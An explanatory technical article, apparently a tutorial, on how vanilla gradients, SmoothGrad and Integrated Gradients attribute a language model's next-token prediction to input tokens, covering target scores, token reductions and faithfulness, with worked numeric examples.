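# Vanilla gradients, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients: how they are computed and why they disagree on the same prediction

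## What a saliency score says about a language model's prediction

Saliency methods give each part of a neural network's input a number for its importance to one prediction. A language model predicts the next word of a text from the words before it, so each of those earlier words gets a score. The result is usually a heat map of the text, with a stronger tint behind higher-scoring words. Researchers and developers use these maps to look for the cause of an error, check that a model relies on sensible evidence, or judge how far to trust an output. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, counts saliency methods among the "highlight explanations" and notes that they typically work on a finished model, without changing or retraining it.

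The vanilla gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients are widely used methods that start from the gradient, a measure of how fast the model's output changes with its input. They often disagree. Ding and Koehn (2021), in *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models*, give an example with a Transformer, the network design behind most of today's language models. Given "U.S. companies wanting to expand in Europe", the model predicts "are" as the next word. Ding and Koehn ran all three methods on this prediction, tinted words with positive scores green and words with negative scores yellow, and got three different colourings. The model, input and prediction were the same each time, so the differences must come from the methods and their settings.

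The model may have reached "are" without relying most on "companies", even though an English speaker would probably expect that word to matter most because it is the plural subject. The problem persists with newer models. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still warn that methods of this kind can explain the same prediction in substantially different ways.

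### From tokens to a score

A language model first splits its text into tokens, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary. A token is often a whole word and sometimes a word fragment or a punctuation mark; in the example, we assume that each of the seven words is one token. The model then looks up each token in the embedding matrix, a table with one row for every vocabulary entry. The row is the token's embedding, a vector of $d$ numbers learned in training, where $d$ commonly ranges from several hundred to several thousand. The sentence is now a grid of seven rows and $d$ columns, and the rest of the model's computation is arithmetic on that grid.

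Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe this arithmetic as a series of additions. Each position in the sentence carries a running vector that starts out as the embedding. In every layer, an attention block adds information from the current and earlier positions, and a feed-forward block adds the result of a further computation on that position alone. After the last layer, the vector at the final position (the one that began as "Europe") is what the model uses to predict the next token. Multiplying it by a second matrix, the unembedding matrix, gives one number for each vocabulary entry. These numbers are the logits. A high logit for "are" means that the model favours "are", but logits can be negative and do not add up to anything in particular, so a function called softmax converts them into probabilities:

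$$P(w) = \frac{e^{z_w}}{\sum_v e^{z_v}}$$

Here $z_w$ is the logit of token $w$, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. For a toy vocabulary of "are", "is" and "have" with logits 4, 2 and 1, softmax gives probabilities of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042.

A saliency method explains a single number, the target score, which can be the logit of the predicted token, its probability, or the logarithm of that probability. The choice matters because softmax computes each probability from all the logits. If the logit of "is" drops from 2 to 0 in the toy example, the probability of "are" rises to 0.936 even though its own logit has not changed. A word that only lowers the logit of "is" can therefore look important for the probability of "are" but unimportant for its logit.

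### Gradients, and why they stop at the embeddings

Suppose that a score $S$ depends on one number $x$. The derivative of $S$ is its slope at the current value of $x$: if the derivative is 3, raising $x$ by 0.01 raises $S$ by about 0.03. With many inputs there is one such slope for each, taken while the others stay fixed, and the list of all of them is the gradient, written $\nabla S$. For a small change $\delta$ in the inputs,

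$$S(x + \delta) \approx S(x) + \nabla S(x) \cdot \delta$$

where the dot means that one multiplies each slope by the change in its input and adds up the products. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients in neural networks, works backwards from the output and delivers all the slopes in one pass. Training uses it to adjust the model's weights. A saliency method leaves the weights alone and asks for the slopes with respect to the input.

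The argument for reading these slopes as importance goes back to *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013), a paper on image classifiers. It begins with a classifier that multiplies every pixel value by a fixed weight and adds up the results, so the size of a pixel's weight shows how much the pixel matters. A deep network is far from linear, but a linear function approximates it close to the actual image, and the entries of the gradient are the weights of that function. A pixel with a large entry needs only a small change to move the score a lot. This reasoning is sound only for images close enough to the original that the approximation holds.

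One cannot change a word by a small amount, so a derivative with respect to a token has no meaning. The number that identifies a token is just a label. If "companies" is entry 2,000 in the vocabulary, entry 2,001 may be any word, and there is no entry 2,000.01. A token's embedding, however, consists of real numbers, and the target score changes smoothly almost everywhere as those numbers change. Gradient methods therefore differentiate with respect to the embeddings, the earliest point in the computation where a small change makes sense.

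Taking the gradient with respect to the embeddings has two drawbacks. First, almost no point near an embedding corresponds to a token, so the gradient describes the model's response to inputs that no text can produce. Ferrando and colleagues mention several later variants of Integrated Gradients that try to cope with the discreteness of text. Second, the gradient has as many entries as the grid of embeddings. With $d = 1{,}000$, the seven words of the example yield 7,000 slopes, and somebody has to choose a rule, called the token reduction, that turns each word's 1,000 slopes into one score. Part of the disagreement between published heat maps comes from this rule.

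### Sensitivity and contribution

An input's "importance" can mean either its sensitivity or its contribution. Suppose the score is $S = w \times x$, with $w = 2$ and $x = 5$. The sensitivity is the derivative of $S$ with respect to $x$, which is $w$, so the score rises by 2 for every unit added to $x$. The contribution is the part of the score that $x$ accounts for, which is $w \times x = 10$. If $x$ falls to zero, the sensitivity is still 2, but the contribution is zero.

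With two inputs the rankings can come apart. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, use the example of a model that predicts a person's capital in ten years from two investments:

$$C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$$

The person has put $100,000 into the first investment and $1,000 into the second. The model's sensitivities to them are 1.05 and 10, so a spare dollar should go into the second, where it adds nearly ten times as much to the prediction. But the first investment accounts for $105,000 of the $115,000 the model predicts, and the second for only $10,000. Both rankings are correct, but sensitivity measures the effect of adding a dollar, while contribution measures how much of the total comes from each investment, so a person who confuses them will draw the wrong conclusion.

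For the sentence about U.S. companies, a word's sensitivity is how much the score for "are" would change if the word's embedding shifted slightly. Its contribution is how much of that score it accounts for, which has to be measured against some reference. In the investment example, the reference was zero dollars. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) observe in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* that people who blame an event on a cause implicitly compare it with what would have happened without that cause. A contribution score for a network therefore needs a baseline, a reference input that stands for absence. For text they suggest all-zero embeddings, though a vector of zeros may not represent "no word" in a language model.

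In a linear model, multiplying a feature's sensitivity by its difference from the baseline gives its contribution, because the slope is the same everywhere. In a neural network, the slope changes between the baseline and the actual input. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) note in *SmoothGrad* that an important feature can have a strong effect overall but a small derivative at the actual input, which they call saturation. For example, a word may already contribute as much as it can to the prediction of "are", so increasing its input slightly changes nothing.

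*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) proves that no saliency map can satisfy both its definition of local attribution and its definition of global attribution, which correspond roughly to sensitivity and contribution. The conflict appears even in the example $S = w \times x$, where a measure of sensitivity has to stay at $w$ as $x$ grows, while a measure of contribution has to grow with $x$.

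A heat map of either quantity has one number per word, so it cannot show that two words matter only in combination, as "not" and "good" do in a film review. It also shows which words mattered but not what the model did with them. Barez and colleagues stress this second limit when they recommend such methods for a first look and for debugging.

### Plausibility and faithfulness

A saliency map can misrepresent the model even when it is clear which quantity the map is meant to show. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its prediction. Earlier work had often treated the two as the same.

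A map that ranks "companies" highest looks plausible for this example. But suppose the model writes "are" after almost any phrase that ends in a place name. A faithful map would then highlight "Europe" and look wrong, while the plausible map would hide the flaw that the user had hoped to find. Ancona and colleagues warn that people prefer explanations that match their own expectations, and so penalise methods that may be closer to what the network does. When a map looks odd, the error could be in the model or in the attribution method, and Sundararajan and colleagues found it hard to tell which. Smilkov and colleagues similarly note that the specks in gradient maps of images could be noise or could be pixels that the network really uses.

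Jacovi and Goldberg go further, arguing that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful to the model by looking at it, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. That seems slightly too strong, since a researcher can plant a known rule in a model and check whether a saliency map reveals it. But for a model without a planted rule, their argument is hard to refute.

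A map can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users soon do better at their task because they trust the answers that come with sensible-looking maps, even though none of the maps shows what the model relied on. Sun therefore treats utility, whether an explanation helps people reach their goal, as a third quality beside the other two. Confusing these qualities can cause harm. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation that is persuasive but unfaithful.

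They would rather ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task or input than reject every method that fails somewhere, since any explanation loses something by simplifying. Ding and Koehn test faithfulness by checking consistency. The scores should stay much the same when the model or the text changes in a way that should not affect the decision process. In their results, more plausible scores were not always more faithful.

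### Where the three methods come from

The vanilla gradient is the derivative of the target score at the actual input. Simonyan and colleagues applied it to deep image classifiers in 2013, crediting an earlier paper that had used a similar technique. SmoothGrad, which Smilkov and colleagues proposed in 2017 to get cleaner maps of images, averages the gradients of many copies of the input, each with a little random noise added. Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues published the same year, accumulates the gradients along a straight line from a baseline to the actual input and scales the result by the difference between the two.

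Vanilla gradients measure sensitivity at one point, SmoothGrad measures it in a small neighbourhood, and Integrated Gradients measures contribution, but this distinction is less clear in practice. To get one score per word, Ding and Koehn took the dot product of each word's gradient with its embedding, which is the step from $w$ to $w \times x$ in the linear example. Their vanilla and SmoothGrad scores for "U.S. companies wanting to expand in Europe" are therefore also estimates of contribution, and the three colourings still differ.

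## Computing the vanilla gradient and reducing it to one score per token

SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients are both computed from vanilla gradients at many inputs, so it helps to understand vanilla gradients first. Software differentiates the network automatically, but the user has to choose which target score to differentiate and how to reduce each token's $d$ slopes to one score. Either choice can change how the tokens rank.

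### One pass forward and one pass back

In pseudocode, the whole procedure is:

```
E      = embedding_matrix[token_ids]      # one row per token, d columns
logits = model(E) at the last position    # forward pass
S      = target(logits)                   # one number, e.g. log P("are")
G      = gradient of S with respect to E  # backward pass, same shape as E
for each token i:
    score[i] = reduce(G[i], E[i])         # e.g. the dot product
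```

The backward pass has to end at `E`, the rows looked up for this input, rather than at the embedding matrix. `E` has a separate row for each token, so if "the" occurs twice, each occurrence gets its own score. In the matrix, both occurrences share one row, and the gradient for that row is the sum of their gradients. Computing the vanilla gradient takes one forward and one backward pass, however long the input is, whereas erasing one token at a time and measuring the change in output takes a separate run of the model for every token.

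Most current language models are decoders, so each position can draw only on its own token and the ones before it. Suppose a user enters "U.S. companies wanting to expand in Europe are hiring" and asks for a saliency map of the prediction "are". The model makes that prediction at the position of "Europe", so "are" and "hiring" cannot affect the target score. Their gradients are exactly zero, and only the seven earlier words can get nonzero scores. A text classifier such as BERT reads the whole input in both directions, so every token can get a nonzero score.

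### Which number to differentiate

Write $y$ for the predicted token, and $z_y$ and $p_y$ for its logit and probability, so that the possible targets are $z_y$, $\log p_y$ and $p_y$. Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula gives

$$\log p_y = z_y - \log \sum_v e^{z_v}$$

By the chain rule, the gradient of the last term is $\sum_v e^{z_v}\nabla z_v$ divided by $\sum_v e^{z_v}$. But $e^{z_v}$ divided by that sum is just $p_v$, so

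$$\nabla \log p_y = \nabla z_y - \sum_v p_v \nabla z_v$$

The gradient of the log-probability is therefore the gradient of $y$'s own logit minus the probability-weighted mean of the gradients of all the logits. The probability needs one more step. The derivative of a logarithm is $\nabla \log p_y = \nabla p_y / p_y$, and hence

$$\nabla p_y = p_y \left( \nabla z_y - \sum_v p_v \nabla z_v \right)$$

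Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, work through the same algebra for image classifiers.

A small example shows how much the choice can matter. It reuses the toy vocabulary of "are", "is" and "have", with logits 4, 2 and 1 and probabilities 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. The dot-product scores are invented. The score of "companies" is 1 for the logit of "are", −1 for "is" and 1 for "have", and the score of "Europe" is 2 for all three. The dot product is linear, so the formulas apply to these scores directly.

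| Target score | "companies" | "Europe" |
|---|---|---|
| Logit of "are" | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Log-probability of "are" | 0.23 | 0 |
| Probability of "are" | 0.19 | 0 |
| Logit of "are" minus logit of "is" | 2.00 | 0 |
| Logit of "are" minus logit of "have" | 0 | 0 |

With the logit as target, "Europe" looks twice as important as "companies". But "Europe" raises the logits of all three verbs by the same amount, which doesn't change the probabilities, so its score is zero with either probability target.

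The gradients of the probability and the log-probability differ only by the factor $p_y$, which is positive and the same for every token of the input. Both gradients therefore rank the tokens the same way, and a vanilla-gradient map of one prediction looks the same with either, as long as its colours show relative scores.

That stops being true once a method averages gradients over several inputs, because $p_y$ changes from input to input. Suppose "are" has probability 0.9 at one input and 0.1 at another. With the log-probability as the target, token A scores 1 and 3 at these inputs, and token B scores 2 and 1. The averages are 2 for A and 1.5 for B. Using the probability as the target multiplies each score by $p_y$ at that input, which gives 0.9 and 0.3 for A, and 1.8 and 0.1 for B. The averages are then 0.6 for A and 0.95 for B, so B ranks first. The probability target gives more weight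 to inputs where the model assigns "are" a higher probability.

An example image in Lerma and Lucas's paper is consistent with this. They compared the two targets using Grad-CAM, which builds a heat map for an image from gradients at a late layer of the network, and RSI Grad-CAM, a variant that gathers gradients along a path of inputs. Changing the target made a barely visible difference to the Grad-CAM maps but altered the RSI Grad-CAM map.

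*The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) ranked prompt tokens by their importance for the logit, log-probability and probability of the same output token, keeping everything else fixed. The Spearman correlation (1 for identical orders, around 0 for unrelated ones) was 0.57 between logit and log-probability, with a 60% overlap in the top five tokens, and 0.62 between logit and probability, with a 54% overlap. Log-probability and probability agreed least, with a correlation of 0.47. Vanilla gradients would have given a correlation of 1 for these two, so the attribution method presumably combined several gradients or added some other step. The results are therefore good evidence that the choice of target matters in practice, but they don't measure its effect on vanilla gradients.

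### Why confident predictions give faint maps

The factors in these formulas also affect the size of the scores. With a vocabulary of only two tokens, the weighted mean simplifies and the gradient of the probability becomes

$$\nabla p_1 = p_1 (1 - p_1)(\nabla z_1 - \nabla z_2)$$

At $p_1 = 0.5$, the factor $p_1(1 - p_1)$ is 0.25. At $p_1 = 0.99$ it is $0.99 \times 0.01 = 0.0099$, about 25 times smaller, even if the logits respond to the input just as strongly as before. The gradient of the log-probability shrinks even more, to a fiftieth, because its factor $1 - p_1$ falls from 0.5 to 0.01. Every token's score shrinks by the same proportion, so the ranking of tokens doesn't change. But someone comparing two predictions on a common colour scale could wrongly conclude that the more confident one depends less on its input.

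One way round this is to differentiate the log-odds, $\log \frac{p_y}{1 - p_y}$. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) recommends this target for a related task, tracing a model's outputs back to its training examples, because the gradient of the log-probability vanishes for tokens that the model predicts confidently. The softmax algebra is the same for saliency maps:

$$\nabla \log \frac{p_y}{1-p_y} = \nabla z_y - \sum_{v \neq y} \frac{p_v}{1-p_y} \nabla z_v = \frac{\nabla \log p_y}{1 - p_y}$$

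The weights $p_v/(1-p_y)$ add up to 1, so the gradient of the log-odds is the gradient of $y$'s logit minus an average of the gradients of the other tokens' logits, weighted toward the likelier tokens. No factor shrinks the result as $p_y$ approaches 1. In the toy example, "companies" gets 1.46 instead of 0.23, and "Europe" stays at zero.

The formula is also relevant to the more familiar targets, log-probability and probability, because at a single input their gradients point in the same direction as the gradient of the log-odds. A map of the log-probability of "are" therefore already compares "are" with every other token the model might have written. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) proves the equivalent identity for Grad-CAM, that the map for a class's probability is a weighted sum of the differences between that class's logit map and those of the other classes.

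### Asking why "are" and not "is"

Often the interesting question concerns one particular rival. Why did the model write "are" rather than "is"? A contrastive target answers this by differentiating the difference between two logits:

$$S = z_{\text{are}} - z_{\text{is}} = \log \frac{p_{\text{are}}}{p_{\text{is}}}$$

The second equality holds because the two log-probabilities contain the same normalising sum, which cancels. In the toy example, "companies" scores 2 on this target, the highest score in its column, as expected if the model uses the plural subject to choose the plural verb. When the rival is "have", which is also plural, "companies" scores zero, so how informative a contrastive map is depends on the choice of rival.

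Yin and Neubig (2022) applied this idea to language models in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*. They argue that predicting a word involves many decisions, about its part of speech, number, tense and meaning, and that an ordinary saliency map merges the evidence for all of them. For example, the language model GPT-2 predicts "barking" after "Can you stop the dog from". Ordinary maps tend to give the highest score to the word just before the prediction, here "from", which explains why the next word is a verb ending in "-ing" but not why it is "barking". When the map instead explains why the model predicted "barking" rather than "crying", "dog" stands out. If the rival word is "walking", "stop" stands out.

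They tested the approach on pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "A sketch of lights doesn't appear" and the ungrammatical version with "don't". For each of 12 types of pair, a rule marked the word that determines which sentence is grammatical, here "sketch". They checked how highly the marked words ranked in maps for GPT-2 and the similar model GPT-Neo. Ordinary maps did not always beat random scores, and contrastive maps did better overall. For most methods, their advantage grew with the distance between the marked word and the prediction.

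This is evidence of plausibility more than of faithfulness, since the rules are based on which word English grammar requires, not which word the model used. In a user study that came closer to testing the model's behaviour, ten graduate students in machine learning guessed which of two words GPT-2 had predicted. They were right 61.38% of the time without a map, 64.00% with ordinary gradient times input and 65.62% with the contrastive version. The difference between the two kinds of map was statistically significant, but small for a task where random guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

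Researchers still use the same target for debugging. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) takes the logit difference between a wrong token that a model produced and a plausible alternative. It traces this difference backwards with relevance propagation, which replaces the ordinary gradient with its own rules for passing scores from layer to layer.

### What a single logit leaves undetermined

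"Europe" in the toy example is an instance of a general problem. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, start with any classifier that ends in a softmax and add the same function $g(x)$ of the input to every logit. Softmax then gives

$$\frac{e^{z_y + g}}{\sum_v e^{z_v + g}} = \frac{e^{g} e^{z_y}}{e^{g} \sum_v e^{z_v}} = p_y$$

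The altered model assigns the same probabilities as the original to every input, but the gradient of its logit is $\nabla z_y + \nabla g$ instead of $\nabla z_y$. Since $g$ can be any differentiable function, it can be chosen to produce any logit map. For example, if $g$ depends steeply enough on the embedding of "in" and on nothing else, "in" gets the highest score.

Lerma and Lucas (2023) built such a model in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*. They increased every logit of a trained image classifier by ten times the total activation in the top left corner of its last pooling layer. Grad-CAM maps based on a logit then highlighted the top left corner, whether the image showed a soccer ball, a maze or a dog. Maps based on the probability did not change.

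The argument is partly relevant even to models that nobody has tampered with in this way. A language model's training loss depends only on the probabilities it gives, so shifting all the logits by the same amount doesn't change the loss. Two training runs could therefore, in principle, produce models with the same probabilities but different logit maps. Lerma and Lucas raise this possibility, but neither they nor Srinivas and Fleuret demonstrate it in a language model. Srinivas and Fleuret are puzzled that logit gradients look as sensible as they do in ordinary image classifiers. They suggest that the logits also encode how typical an image is of its class, and report that gradients look better when training strengthens that connection. If they are right, a logit map partly shows what makes an input typical of its class rather than what decided the prediction.

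Some direct evidence suggests that the probability is closer to the decision than the logit is. In *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025) repeated an earlier study's experiments on nine image classifiers. They changed each image's pixels slightly along a gradient. Following the gradient of the correct class's logit raised that logit. Following the gradient of a contrastive target, either the class's log-odds or its logit minus the strongest rival's, raised the class's probability and the classifier's accuracy. The accuracy result is the useful one, because each gradient is expected to raise its own target.

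A second experiment used photographs for which a bird classifier gave substantial probability to two species. Eriksson and colleagues kept only the regions that, according to Grad-CAM, supported the less likely species, and blurred the rest. Before blurring, that species had on average 28.8% of the two species' combined probability. Its share rose to 46.1% with a logit map and to 75.9% with a probability map. The two species' logit maps looked much alike, while their probability maps were nearly negatives of each other. These results are for images, and a language model has far more possible outputs, but it ends in the same softmax.

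The raw logit is the weakest choice for answering "why this token?", because it changes when the same amount is added to every logit. The probability, the log-probability, the log-odds and the difference between two logits don't. Published work still varies in which target it uses. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) takes the logit as the standard target for models with several classes, and *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) explains the logit of the next generated token. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) uses the log-probability.

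The best argument for the logit is that its gradient does not shrink when the model is confident, and Lerma and Lucas accept this as an exception to their general preference for probabilities. But the log-odds and the logit difference have the same advantage without the logit's weakness. No target removes every ambiguity. Srinivas and Fleuret note that models with nearly the same training loss can have very different loss gradients. For a single correct answer, that loss is the negative log-probability.

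### Answers of several tokens

When the output is a phrase or a paragraph, each of its tokens is a separate prediction. By the time the model predicts the third token of an answer, the first two belong to its input, so they get scores next to the words of the prompt. One option is to make a separate map for every output token, with one backward pass each. The other is to explain the answer as a whole through its log-probability, which is a sum:

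$$\log P(w_1, \ldots, w_m \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_{k=1}^{m} \log P(w_k \mid \text{prompt}, w_1, \ldots, w_{k-1})$$

In practice, one feeds the prompt and the finished answer to the model together, takes each answer token's log-probability from the position before it, adds these up and runs one backward pass. The last answer token gets no score because no log-probability in the sum uses it as an input.

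The gradient of the summed log-probability is the sum of the answer tokens' gradients. With the dot product, a prompt word that makes one answer token more likely and another less likely can therefore score near zero. Each token's gradient also carries the factor $1 - p$, so a token with probability 0.4 counts 60 times as much as one with probability 0.99 if their log-odds are equally sensitive to the input. As a result, the map of a long answer may mostly explain the few tokens with lower probabilities. That could be what the user wants, but it would mislead a reader who takes the map for an explanation of the answer's content. Computing a separate map for each answer token avoids both effects, but leaves dozens or hundreds of maps to read.

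*GBC* (2026), a method for improving systems of several cooperating language models, differentiates the product of the token probabilities instead of the sum of their logarithms. As with $p$ and $\log p$, both give the same ranking at a single input, because the gradients differ only by a positive factor, here the probability of the entire answer. For 50 tokens with a probability of 0.8 each, that factor is about 0.000014, so the sum of logarithms is easier to handle numerically.

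The target can also contrast two whole answers. *GrAInS* (2025) looks for the input tokens that push a model towards a preferred answer and away from a dispreferred one. It applies Integrated Gradients to the log-probability of the preferred answer minus that of the dispreferred one.

### From a vector to a score

Different ways of reducing a token's gradient to one score can disagree, even in a simple example with two tokens and two-dimensional embeddings. Token 1 has the gradient (0.6, −0.8) and the embedding (0.8, 0.6). Token 2 has the gradient (0.3, 0.1) and the embedding (1, 1).

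| Token reduction | Token 1 | Token 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Dot product with the embedding | 0 | 0.4 |
| L1 norm (sum of the absolute slopes) | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| L2 norm (length of the gradient) | 1 | 0.32 |
| Mean of the slopes | −0.1 | 0.2 |

The two norms rank token 1 first, while the dot product and the mean rank token 2 first. The model, input and target score are the same in every row.

The L2 norm of a token's gradient is the steepest slope of the target score with respect to that token's embedding. Moving the embedding by 0.01 in the most effective direction raises the score by 0.01 for token 1 and by 0.0032 for token 2. The L1 norm also measures sensitivity, but to a change in which every coordinate can move by 0.01 at once.

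The dot product of a token's gradient and its embedding uses the linear approximation to estimate how much the target score would fall if the embedding were shrunk to zero. Token 1's gradient is at a right angle to its embedding, so slightly lengthening or shortening the embedding has almost no effect on the target score, but moving it along the gradient has a strong effect. Gradient times input therefore gives token 1 a score of zero, even though the model is sensitive to it.

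The mean is the hardest to justify. It measures the effect of raising all coordinates of the embedding together, a direction with no particular meaning. Suppose we flip the sign of the second coordinate in every embedding and adjust the model's weights to match. The model's behavior, the dot products and the norms all stay the same. But the gradients are now (0.6, 0.8) and (0.3, −0.1), so the means become 0.7 and 0.1, and the order of the two tokens reverses. With a thousand coordinates, positive and negative slopes also tend to cancel in the mean.

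Reductions differ in whether they keep the sign. A norm is never negative, so a word that works against "are" can get the same score as a word that supports it. Yin and Neubig left norm-based maps out of their user study partly for this reason. The dot product keeps the sign, which let Ding and Koehn tint words in two colours.

The dot product also depends on the length of the embedding, unlike the gradient norms. If token 2's embedding were (2, 2) and its gradient stayed the same, its dot product would double to 0.8, while its gradient norms would not change. This is reasonable for a measure of contribution, because a longer embedding puts more into the computation, but it means that a word can get a high score simply because its embedding is long.

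This results from choosing zero as the point of comparison. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) compared two networks that recognise handwritten digits, one taking pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other from −1 to 0. The networks computed the same function, apart from the shift in their inputs. Their raw gradients were identical, but gradient times input gave different maps.

The same can happen with embeddings. If we add (1, −1) to both embeddings in the example and the model subtracts it again in its first step, the gradients and predictions don't change. But the dot products go from 0 and 0.4 to 1.4 and 0.6, so token 1 now ranks first. The dot product is informative only to the extent that an all-zero embedding is a sensible stand-in for a missing word.

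None of these reductions has become the standard. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) traces the dot product to a paper from 2014, the L1 norm to 2016, the L2 norm to 2018 and the mean to 2020. Yin and Neubig use the L1 norm and the dot product, *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* uses the L2 norm, and *GBC* uses both the L1 norm and the product with the input. Sarpong and Commey argue that anyone who publishes an attribution should report the assumptions behind it. For a vanilla-gradient map, the report has to include the choice of target score and token reduction.

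### An early comparison of mean and L2 norm

The best-known test of reductions, *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020), predates today's large language models. Atanasova and colleagues trained three kinds of classifier, including the Transformer BERT, on three tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another, whether a film review is positive, and what sentiment a tweet expresses. Human annotators had marked the words that justify the right answer. Atanasova and colleagues reduced each gradient once with the mean and once with the L2 norm. They did the same for gradient times input, first multiplying each slope by the matching coordinate of the embedding.

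They measured agreement with the annotators by average precision, which is 1 when all the marked words come first in the ranking. For BERT on the sentence task, the results were:

| Scores | Mean | L2 norm |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.614 | 0.615 |
| Gradient times input | 0.356 | 0.624 |

Random scores reached 0.297. For gradient times input, the L2 norm did better than the mean in eight of the nine combinations of classifier and task. A second test masked the highest-scoring words step by step and measured the classifier's performance at each step, so a lower area under the curve meant more faithful scores. On this test, the L2 norm did better than the mean in all nine combinations. For BERT on the sentence task, gradient times input had an area of 37.05 with the L2 norm and 56.98 with the mean, which is no better than the 56.05 for random scores.

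Atanasova and colleagues suspect that averaging so many values smooths out the differences between words. That would explain the poor results for gradient times input but not the near tie in the first row, where averaging positive and negative slopes should have hurt the results just as much. A guess from the numbers is that the "mean" in that row was an average of absolute slopes, which would explain the near tie because it ranks words exactly as the L1 norm does.

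The second row's reduction, the mean of the products of slopes and coordinates, is the dot product divided by $d$. Dividing by $d$ does not change a ranking, so the reduction that did so badly in these tests ranks tokens exactly as the dot product does. Ding and Koehn chose the dot product for language models after finding that a vector norm did much worse.

Part of the conflict may come from the sign of the scores. Annotators mark words as relevant or not, but a ranking by signed scores puts words with strongly negative scores at the bottom. The sign cannot explain the masking test, though, because removing the words with the most positive scores first should have hurt the classifier most. The dot product seems to have estimated contribution poorly in those classifiers. It may work better in a decoder that predicts the next word, but a result on one kind of model doesn't establish how well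 it works on the other.

The vanilla gradient has two weaknesses whichever target and reduction are used. Because of saturation, a word that contributed a great deal to the output can have a gradient near zero. The gradient can also fluctuate rapidly between inputs that produce nearly the same output, so the scores for any one input may depend a good deal on chance.

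## Computing SmoothGrad: averaging gradients over noisy copies of the input

Smilkov and colleagues designed SmoothGrad to average out the gradient's rapid fluctuations between nearly identical inputs. It makes $n$ copies of the input, adds different random noise to each, computes a vanilla gradient for every copy and averages the results:

$$\text{SmoothGrad}(E) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \nabla S(E + \varepsilon_k), \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

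Here $E$ is the grid of embeddings and $S$ is the target score. Each $\varepsilon_k$ is a grid of the same shape as $E$, with entries drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. The user has to choose $\sigma$ and $n$ as well as a target score and a token reduction.

### The algorithm

```
E     = embedding_matrix[token_ids]
total = 0
repeat n times:
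    noise  = normal(mean 0, std sigma, same shape as E)
    logits = model(E + noise) at the last position
    S      = target(logits)              # same target token every time
    total  = total + gradient of S with respect to (E + noise)
G     = total / n
for each token i:
    score[i] = reduce(G[i], E[i])        # E[i] without noise
```

Every noisy copy uses the same target token. If the map is for "are", each copy contributes the gradient for "are", even if the model would predict a different token for that copy. SmoothGrad takes $n$ forward and $n$ backward passes, so 50 samples require 50 times as much computation as a vanilla gradient. The copies are independent, so they can run in parallel if memory allows.

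The last line multiplies the averaged gradient by the clean embedding, but some software multiplies before averaging. Captum, an attribution library for the PyTorch framework, runs a complete attribution method on each noisy copy and averages the outputs. If that method is gradient times input, each gradient meets its own noisy embedding. For a token with embedding $e$, noise $\varepsilon$ and gradient $g$, the average is then

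$$\mathbb{E}[(e + \varepsilon)\cdot g] = e \cdot \mathbb{E}[g] + \mathbb{E}[\varepsilon \cdot g]$$

The first term is the score with the clean embedding. The second is generally not zero, because the gradient depends on the noise. With a single coordinate and $S = x^2$, multiplying the gradient by the clean embedding gives $2x^2$ on average. Multiplying by the noisy embedding gives $2x^2 + 2\sigma^2$, so even a token with $x = 0$ would get a positive score. The clean embedding is the better choice, since the score should describe the token actually in the text.

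The quantity averaged under the name "SmoothGrad" is not always a plain gradient. *Fine-grained Analysis of Brain-LLM Alignment through Input Attribution* (2025) uses Captum to average Integrated Gradients over noisy inputs and calls the result SmoothGrad. Smilkov and colleagues had also tried this combination, but as an extension of their method.

### The original evidence

Smilkov and colleagues tested Inception v3, an image classifier, on images along a straight line from a photograph to a copy with noise too faint for a person to notice. The classifier labelled every image correctly, but the partial derivatives for a single pixel's red, green and blue values changed a great deal, even relative to the largest entry of the gradient. According to studies cited in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (2025), gradient noise grows with a network's depth.

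To choose $\sigma$, "SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise" compared maps at several noise levels, each expressed as a percentage of the range between the smallest and largest pixel values. Noise of 10% to 20% gave the best balance between sharpening the map and keeping the structure of the photograph, although the best level varied from image to image. Averaging more than 50 noisy copies hardly changed the maps. In a random sample of 200 images, the SmoothGrad maps were consistently more coherent than those from vanilla gradients or Integrated Gradients.

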